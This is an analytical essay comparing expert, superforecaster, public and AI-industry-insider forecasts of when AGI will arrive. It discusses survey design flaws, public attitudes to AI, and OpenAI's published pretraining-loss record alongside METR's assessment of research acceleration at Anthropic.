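LEAP tries to avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly and asking precise questions. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The research team includes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

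The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" more broadly than the AI Impacts survey does. The 277 experts who answered its August and September 2025 questions were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Because fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, the mix is reasonable for predicting how AI will affect society but strange for judging whether a transformer can reason.

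Wave 8, from April and May 2026, had the most carefully defined AGI question of any of these surveys. To qualify, a system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work. A footnote to the same post instead describes the question as AI beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is stricter about the level of performance but looser about the share of tasks.

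The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Treating the medians as one person's forecast and multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050.

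Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction by 2100, giving a median probability of 0.38% compared with the experts' 3%. The 2026 dates for AGI show no such divide. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters' average rating of AI's expected importance by 2040 had also risen more than the experts', from 7.50 to 7.89 compared with 7.86 to 8.06. On this scale, level 7 is the technology of a decade and level 8 the technology of a century.

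The superforecasters also expected faster progress in the near future. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. At least in this panel, people with a good forecasting record but little technical training were no more sceptical than the experts.

Panelists also considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's post on the wave gives no results for this question and doesn't break down the AGI forecasts by type of expert. The median of 2050 could hide a large disagreement. Computer scientists might expect AGI in 2040, for example, and economists in 2065. Publishing that breakdown would help show whether technical knowledge leads to a different answer.

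### When 23% is not a probability

An early LEAP question caused a dispute about how to report such forecasts. Panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what share of the panel would say, at that time, that each scenario best matched reality. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel's first results, reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

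The LEAP survey asked experts to predict what share of a panel would choose "rapid" progress, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A critic raised the problem on an online forum, and titotal explained it in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they see. The expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. The institute reported this answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who gave it could believe the chance was 10%.

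The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario matches the world most closely. The AGI question in Wave 8 does not have this flaw, because experts estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. But they are still forecasting what other people will say. An expert who believes that AGI will exist in 2035, but that half the panel will not recognize it until 2045, should answer 2045.

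The critic also objected to the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* quotes the slow scenario, in which AI can write literature reviews like a capable PhD student and do fairly standard work in homes and factories, but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The critic thought this was far too optimistic for the lowest option. Anyone who expected less progress had no option that matched their view, and seeing such a high minimum might make faster progress seem more normal.

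The objection to the design is fair, since a set of options should include an outcome with less progress than its designers expect. It's less clear that the scenario was too optimistic about research. It describes AI that rarely solves hard problems, and the mathematical results of 2026 have already gone beyond that with four years left.

### The effect of who answers

Forecast dates for AGI depend on who is asked at least as much as on how AGI is defined. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an online survey, open to anyone, that collected forecasts for 2025. The survey's median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Grace and colleagues report that in 2025 the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 2031.

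LEAP's experts gave 2050, 20 years later than these forecasters. If definitions explained the gap, LEAP's date should be the earlier one, because its definition should be easier to meet in most respects. It requires AI to beat professionals at 90% of tasks, while the AI Futures definition requires it to beat humans at all of them. LEAP's date may be later partly because LEAP also requires AGI to be affordable and the panel to agree that it exists. But the more obvious explanation is that people who forecast AI progress online in their free time tend to expect a lot of progress.

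In early 2026, people described as leaders and key thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey at a Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. One reader noticed that their dates for advanced AI seemed about ten times less uncertain than those of the AI Impacts respondents. He thought this was because the summit survey used a softer definition, which required AI to do 90% of something rather than all of it. Another reader replied that the results differed mainly because the surveys covered different people.

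LEAP supports the second view. Its definition also uses 90%, but its experts' dates still span 26 years between the 25% and 75% marks. The 59 people who attend the same summit have probably read many of the same arguments, and people who reject those arguments have less reason to attend, so the group's agreement should not count as 59 separate pieces of evidence.

The safety leaders may still be right. People who think AGI is close have a good reason to work on its dangers, and through that work they have probably thought about the question for longer than most researchers. AAAI's respondents are also self-selected, since they chose to join a mostly academic community where fewer people have gone to a company to build AGI. A survey of either group mainly shows what people with that background believe.

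### Have the respondents studied the question?

People who publish at leading AI conferences have shown that they can do machine learning research, but they may not have studied the future of AI. Only 7.6% of the AI Impacts respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive. Grace and colleagues mention this to show that people with strong prior views did not dominate the survey. The figure supports that, but it also means that more than nine in ten respondents were giving an opinion on a question they had not thought about extensively.

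Another survey, from 2025, tested how well 111 AI experts knew the literature on AI safety. Most of them (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the field's basic ideas. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves, because these are useful for almost any goal. The experts least concerned about risk were also the least familiar with such ideas.

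Reading more about the danger might make these researchers worry more, but it is also likely that people who are already worried read more about it. A researcher could also have decided, perhaps correctly, that the literature rests on a wrong picture of how AI systems work, and so not read it closely. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those who answered a question on the subject thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

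Not having heard of instrumental convergence weakens a researcher's opinion on catastrophic risk far more than their opinion on whether LLMs will reach AGI, because the concept is about what an advanced AI would do. Relevant reading on whether LLMs will reach AGI would include scaling laws, studies of how models generalise, and psychological research on general intelligence, but none of these surveys tested respondents' knowledge of those subjects. An engineer might know the first two very well and hardly any of the psychology, while the reverse would be true of many cognitive scientists.

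### Since the autumn of 2026

On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, the AI Impacts team asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress while 39% chose faster. Comparing the two results can't show that opinion has changed unless the surveys used similar samples and wording. The 2023 survey didn't offer "stopping" as an answer, and it asked what would make respondents optimistic, which is not quite the same as what they favour.

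Researchers could support slowing down AI whether or not they think current methods lead to AGI, so a majority for a slowdown does not show that most of them think so. Some may want a slowdown because they expect current methods to lead to AGI, while others may be thinking of jobs, misinformation or cyberattacks, which AI can make worse without being AGI.

No large survey appears to have repeated AAAI's question about scaling since GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results that followed. AI Impacts ran another round of its own survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. That was still the newest post on Grace's project blog in May 2026. The answers in that round were also collected before Astra.

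The result of a repeat survey is hard to predict. The AI Impacts forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier around the release of ChatGPT, so researchers can change their minds quickly when they see a striking result. But LEAP's experts barely changed their forecasts of AI's importance between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, although the models improved a great deal. Many doubters could also accept everything Astra has done and credit it to reinforcement learning, proof checkers and the harness, which they may never have counted as scaling. To find out, a new survey would have to list these additions and ask respondents which of them, together with more computing power, they think would be enough for AGI.

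## How do the public's views differ, and does knowing more about AI change them?

Since 2024, surveys have generally found that the American public expects less of AI than experts do and also likes it less. These findings are separate, because a person can be sure that machines will soon outdo people and still dread it. Pollsters ask about approval far more often than about capability, and hardly ever about AGI.

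### What the public expects AI to do

LEAP, the standing panel, provides the best comparison of expectations because about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the first three waves, which began in June 2025, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and for more in 21%. In the rest, the two groups did not differ detectably. The last row of the table comes from the April and May 2026 wave.

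| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours with help from generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles at the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of the group expecting AI to master the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |
| Average chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
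| Year when AI will succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |

Working hours and taxi rides depend on prices, habits and law as well as on what machines can do. The mathematics and software questions come closest to measuring capability alone, and the public was more doubtful on both.

The two groups' predictions overlap a good deal. According to the institute, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance, or about 58 times in 100 instead of 50.

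The public and experts also nearly agree about the immediate future. In spring 2026, both groups forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's median forecast was already too low.

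The forecasts diverge further into the future. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. The experts' date of 2030 implies a doubling roughly every 20 months, and the public's date of 2037 implies one about every four and a half years. The length of tasks that AI completes half the time had been doubling about every seven months, so both groups were predicting a slowdown, a drastic one in the public's case.

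The public does not think present AI is stupid, though. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a poll comparing AI's thinking ability with that of 14 people, including the respondent. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more Americans rated above AI than below it.

### Whether and when AGI will arrive

LEAP's post on its AGI question gives dates for experts and superforecasters but not for the public, and no poll from 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample when AGI will arrive. The closest recent result is from a national poll published in March. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

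In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedish adults whether AGI would come. They invited a random sample of 4,046, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of them put it more than 20 years away. By comparison, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs.

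More of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job (28.4%). Those who expected only the first may have been inconsistent, but a machine could conceivably escape human control without being able to do physical jobs such as cutting hair or fitting kitchens. The survey's definition of AGI included physical work, so 28.4% probably understates how many would have expected an AGI that works only on a computer.

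Several years earlier, Americans expected AGI much sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which 2,000 US adults estimated the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% within ten years, by 2028, and 70% by 2038. The GovAI team combined the answers in the same way as the AI Impacts survey and estimated that the public saw a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers polled in 2016. Toby Walsh found a similar gap in a study published in 2018, in which the median reader of a news article about AI said 2039 and the median expert said 2061.

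The public seemed to expect faster progress than experts in 2018 and slower progress in 2025, but people who knew equally little could have given both sets of answers, because the questions were very different. People with no idea whether something will happen often say "about 50%", which looks like a bold forecast when the question is about the next ten years. LEAP asks for particular quantities that have been small so far, such as the share of taxi rides without a driver, and people with no idea may then stay close to today's figure. The experts' forecasts did change, with their date coming forward to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

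### Approval is a different question

The largest recent comparison of attitudes is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, whose subjects included business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. It did not weight the experts' answers, so they represent only the experts who replied.

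| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
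| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

None of these questions measures belief in AGI. The ones about jobs come closest, but their results conflict. The public expects more job losses overall than experts do, but fewer among truck drivers. The truck-driver answers fit LEAP's finding that the public expects slower progress in autonomous vehicles. The overall figure may reflect how people think employers will behave more than what they think machines can do.

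The gap in approval may also reflect people's circumstances more than their knowledge. An AI researcher who expects to benefit from AI is probably right, and a cashier who expects to be worse off because of it might be right too.

Experts also disagree among themselves, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. Those figures and the overall 56% imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the expert figure would be about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

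Pew's results also cast some doubt on LEAP's public sample. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, almost the same share as among Pew's experts. But 42% of LEAP's public also expected this, compared with 17% of Pew's. A shift in national mood is unlikely to explain this gap, because Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Differences in the answer options may explain some of it. But LEAP drew its public largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weighting them by demographics does not correct for their unusual interest in technology. If people who like AI also expect it to be more capable, experts and the public differ more on capability than LEAP shows.

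In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents to an October poll described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". These answers imply that people take the technology seriously, but not that they expect AGI.

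Many people are also both hopeful and worried. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that, of 2,519 Americans surveyed in October 2025, 65.9% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter must have agreed with both. A single scale from "good" to "bad" can't show such mixed views, so Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, grouped 2,700 Americans by their views of risks and benefits together.

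Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found that scientists were more positive and more ambivalent about AI than the public, and less often sceptical. This does not show that the scientists' views are more accurate. Their ambivalence, meaning that they see both large benefits and large risks, may come from knowing more, but nobody can yet check whether AI's benefits will outweigh its harms. Scientists may also like AI because it is useful in their own work. To find out who is more accurate, researchers need forecasts that events can prove wrong, like LEAP's.

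### People who know less may use AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that 64% of 301 people surveyed online expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer would have aimed AI products at customers who know more about AI.

Tully and colleagues found the reverse. They gave people a multiple-choice test about AI, with 17 or 25 questions, and measured how inclined they were to use AI, which they called "receptivity". The table gives the correlation between test scores and receptivity, calculated from the published test statistics. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that people with higher scores were always less receptive.

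| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to let AI write assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults, with quotas to match the population | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people online | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
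| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

In the sample of US adults, a person who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly would on average be one point less inclined towards AI on a seven-point scale. Knowledge accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people at the strongest correlation (−0.32) and half a percent at the weakest. The team also compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI in those with more AI talent, but it measured talent by things like job titles and programming activity, which are weak evidence of what ordinary citizens know.

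Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. This should apply mainly to tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. In their last study, with another 1,006 people, participants who knew less about AI had a stronger preference for using it for such tasks. For tasks that both people and machines can obviously do, the preference was stronger among those who knew more.

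Two other measurements in the fourth sample matter more for the argument about AGI than receptivity does. People who knew more about AI tended to rate it as more capable of tasks such as composing a song, driving a car or piloting a plane (a correlation of about 0.15), and to fear its effect on humanity less (about −0.11). So people who knew less were more willing to adopt AI, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. This research therefore doesn't support the claim that only ignorant people believe in AI's abilities.

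Careless answers could have produced some of these results. A participant who answers at random fails the knowledge test and lands near the middle of every scale. Reported use of AI averaged about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so that participant would appear to know little about AI but use it more than most. Random answers would also lower the ratings of AI's capability if most attentive people gave high ones. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, but one of these asked for the answer to 12 − 4, which a careless person can easily get right.

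The test also covered regulation and where companies use AI, so a high score does not mean someone understands how a neural network learns. Because nobody taught the participants about AI, the studies can't show that learning more would change a person's mind.

### Does technical knowledge affect belief in AGI?

Few studies address belief in AGI directly, and they disagree on whether it is stronger or weaker among people with more expertise. In GovAI's survey, the 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat lower probabilities than the rest. Their median was 50% by 2028, against 54% for the others, and 73% by 2068, against 88%. In LEAP, however, people with more expertise expect more progress than the public does.

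Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their Swedish respondents into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics by their expectations of AI's good and bad effects. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but were not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalents. The analysis left out the question about AGI, and people's ratings of their own knowledge may not match what they actually know.

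These findings may fit together if knowledge draws people towards whatever experts believe at the time. In 2018 experts gave later dates than the public did, so learning about AI would have made people more cautious. By 2025 experts expected more than the public did, so learning about AI would have raised people's expectations. If so, a well-informed lay person's opinion is partly a copy of expert opinion and, under Goldman's argument about followers, adds little evidence of its own.

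Specialised training seems to have only a limited effect on forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts by LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters are mostly lay people on AI, but 69% of the time their forecasts were indistinguishable from the experts'. The public may differ from all these groups because it follows AI news less closely or is less used to thinking in probabilities. None of these forecasts was about whether current methods will be enough for AGI, and technical training could still make a difference on that question.

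### Can messages from experts change people's minds?

What people read can change their attitudes to AI. In a survey experiment, respondents read mock news articles that stressed either AI's benefits and potential or its risks, and the article they read strongly influenced their beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But a one-sided article is different from a message about what experts think. No experiment seems to have tested whether people change their own estimates after being told that experts disagree about AGI.

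Such an experiment would need to record each person's view beforehand, because an average could hide the effect. Suppose half the participants think there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and half think 10%. If they all move to 50% on hearing that experts are divided, the average stays at 50%, even though everyone has changed their mind.

The effect would also depend on whether people trust the experts. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that a national panel of US adults, surveyed from 2023 to 2025, viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists, so people in both parties may at least be willing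 to listen to an AI expert.

### The deficit model

Many scientists and officials have assumed that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it will win them over. Critics named this assumption the deficit model.

Sociologists of science object that people often have good reasons for distrust that learning more science would not remove. People may judge an institution by its record, as Brian Wynne found among the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who had seen official predictions fail on their own land. They may also accept every technical fact and still object to who controls the technology or who bears the risk. For example, explaining how transformers work does not address people's worries about losing their jobs.

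Research on other technologies supports the sociologists. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that people with the strongest views, for or against, tend to be confident that they understand the science, whether or not they do. Of the 105 people in the study who strongly rejected genetic modification, 92 did not hold strongly negative views on trust in science or on hype. Their knowledge scores did not form a single cluster, and they seem to have included a group of older, well-educated people who did not simply lack information.

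Pew's survey is an even better test of whether distrust comes from ignorance, because it includes experts on AI. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts and the public were also about equally worried that regulation would be too weak. Greater familiarity with AI has not made the public view it more favorably either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that views of AI science did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025.

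Direct experience may still affect attitudes. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that Americans' concern about AI varied with whether they had used a chatbot, their trust in science and their preference for precaution. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* describes US focus groups on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). Participants who had taken a hands-on class in making deepfakes were generally positive about the technology, but they had chosen to take the class, so they may have been positive beforehand.

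The title of that study refers to a saying among sociologists of science that research looks more certain and more impressive from further away. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that O'Donovan and colleagues thought their survey of AI researchers supported the saying, because the people closest to the technology were more uncertain than the public debate suggests. The focus groups suggest the opposite about attitudes. Knowing a technology well could make people like it more and also make them less sure how it will develop.

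The sociologists' case is about trust and approval, where people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. It is weaker on questions of fact. For example, someone may think a chatbot cannot do research-level mathematics because it could not in 2023. That person lacks information, and providing it would help.

### Which mistakes do lay people make?

Fewer errors by the public have been documented than experts' complaints would suggest. Lay people know little about AI in general. The 1,006 US adults in Tully and colleagues' work had a median score of 13 out of 25. Some people also assume that a machine that performs like a human must have a humanlike mind, but a program can predict which jokes people will laugh at without finding anything funny. Tully and colleagues cite interviews in which teachers of machine learning said their students readily attributed human qualities to it. This error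 could lead people to think a fluent chatbot is wiser than it is, or that a machine without feelings can't do a task that doesn't require them.

Distrusting AI companies, wanting slower progress and doubting that current methods lead to AGI are not errors of this kind, since many experts hold the same views.

Lay people have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 only 6% of LEAP's public respondents expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but GPT-6 Astra had nearly done so by September 2026. The experts did better, but only 23% of them expected it.

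## Are people inside AI companies better placed to judge?

Employees of the leading AI companies have an advantage in judging what the next models will do, because they can use those models months before anyone else. They also know which experiments failed. Companies seldom publish failures, so when a new model disappoints, an outsider can't tell whether its makers tried a much bigger version and gained nothing, which would be evidence against scaling, or never tried one.

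It is less clear that working inside an AI company is an advantage in judging whether current AI leads to AGI. Most employees are also paid partly in shares, so they have a financial stake in the answer.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The figures gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare what they had believed with what insiders had known. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish them took some thought because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

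OpenAI measured its models' loss on part of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data so that no model could have memorised it. One unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese newspaper. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the model's perplexity was e⁰·⁷³², or about 2.1. On average, its uncertainty about the next token was about the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

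In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures, one before and one after a turning point in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months.

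No outsider could have known these numbers, or that OpenAI had an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it was selling. But outsiders had been arguing for years about what the numbers would show. In 2025 Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and Sutskever said the age of scaling was over. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) recalls repeatedly saying in 2025 that pretraining had not plateaued.

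People who thought pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had a similar loss despite being released almost three years apart. In between, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and post-training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. Raschka thinks the record confirms his view. It does confirm that pretraining could still improve, and GPT-4.5 suggests that a larger model predicted text better even in the years when loss was otherwise flat. But OpenAI's main models hardly improved at predicting text in 2025.

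Public evidence was enough to show that this did not mean AI as a whole had stalled. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of what models can do. Three rose faster from about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate. Models can also improve a great deal without any change in their pretraining loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same loss still gained ability about half as fast as the best ones did overall.

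Outsiders may have had enough information to explain the turn in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that people already knew OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had also described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up, and trained larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks any more dramatic explanation has to be better than this one.

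If that is right, the new rate is unlikely to last. The total fall in loss from 2022 to November 2026 averages about 0.045 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. OpenAI's staff can tell which explanation is correct because they know how much computing power went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would let everyone else check.

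The record has other weaknesses. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it used only a small amount of code. OpenAI also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so unless the company corrected for the change, progress in those years would look smaller than it was. This could not explain the turn in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's suspicion, but calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, which would show whether the pattern is limited to OpenAI.

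OpenAI kept the record private while it was flat and would have helped the sceptics, and published it once it showed rapid progress. Pachocki's stated reason may be sincere, and the timing does not make the figures wrong. But it means the public sees only the private evidence that companies choose to release, and readers have reason to wonder what the companies are not publishing now.

Insiders would have learned little about AGI even from a complete record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

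### When the evidence stays private

At the launch of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, Pachocki told reporters that AI progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Tokenfeed, which treats AI news as comedy, made fun of him in *OpenAI's chief scientist finds AI's pace surprisingly slow, promises to fix that*. Given the loss record, both his assessment and his promise look accurate. His listeners had no way to know that, because a chief scientist with no improvements in development could have made the same promise.

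Companies can get around this problem by letting an independent group examine the evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers have to take those conclusions on trust, but they come from a group that does not sell the models.

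The assessment also shows that people with full access to the evidence can know the numbers and still be unsure what they mean. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Outsiders could still learn something from the published part. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote that the acceleration was much greater than he had expected, if the assessment is taken at face value. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways. One version that fits quite well has a single jump when the company's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would be a more modest acceleration. In either case, faster research would bring AGI closer only if the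 research leads toward it.

### What 25 researchers said in private

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared insiders and academics directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, and whether this would lead to explosive growth, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last.

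Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. The former employees were split.

The groups' views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change rather than a sudden takeoff. Sixteen of the 25 people expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth. Only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked or had worked elsewhere. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

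Among the participants, a former company researcher thought the divide came largely from first-hand experience, because people in the labs remember objections from two and four years ago and have seen them turn out false. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where anyone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A PhD student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

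These interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but not of how many insiders hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants recommend further participants. People tend to recommend those they know, who often think as they do, although the interviewers did ask for people who might disagree. The other fifteen came from papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI. The academics among them had probably thought about the question more than most of their colleagues, so the gap between companies and universities as a whole could be larger or smaller than the interviews suggest. The researchers also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts for their charts of who believed what, and nobody measured whether a second reader would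 have sorted them the same way.

### Money, selection and shared beliefs

No study appears to have tested whether pay affects insiders' beliefs about AGI. A good study would compare employees who hold many shares with those who hold few, or survey the same people before and after they joined. The suspicion that pay biases insiders is reasonable but unproven. Daniel Kokotajlo is one case against it. He left OpenAI in 2024 still expecting AGI soon, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company although he thought this would cost him his shares.

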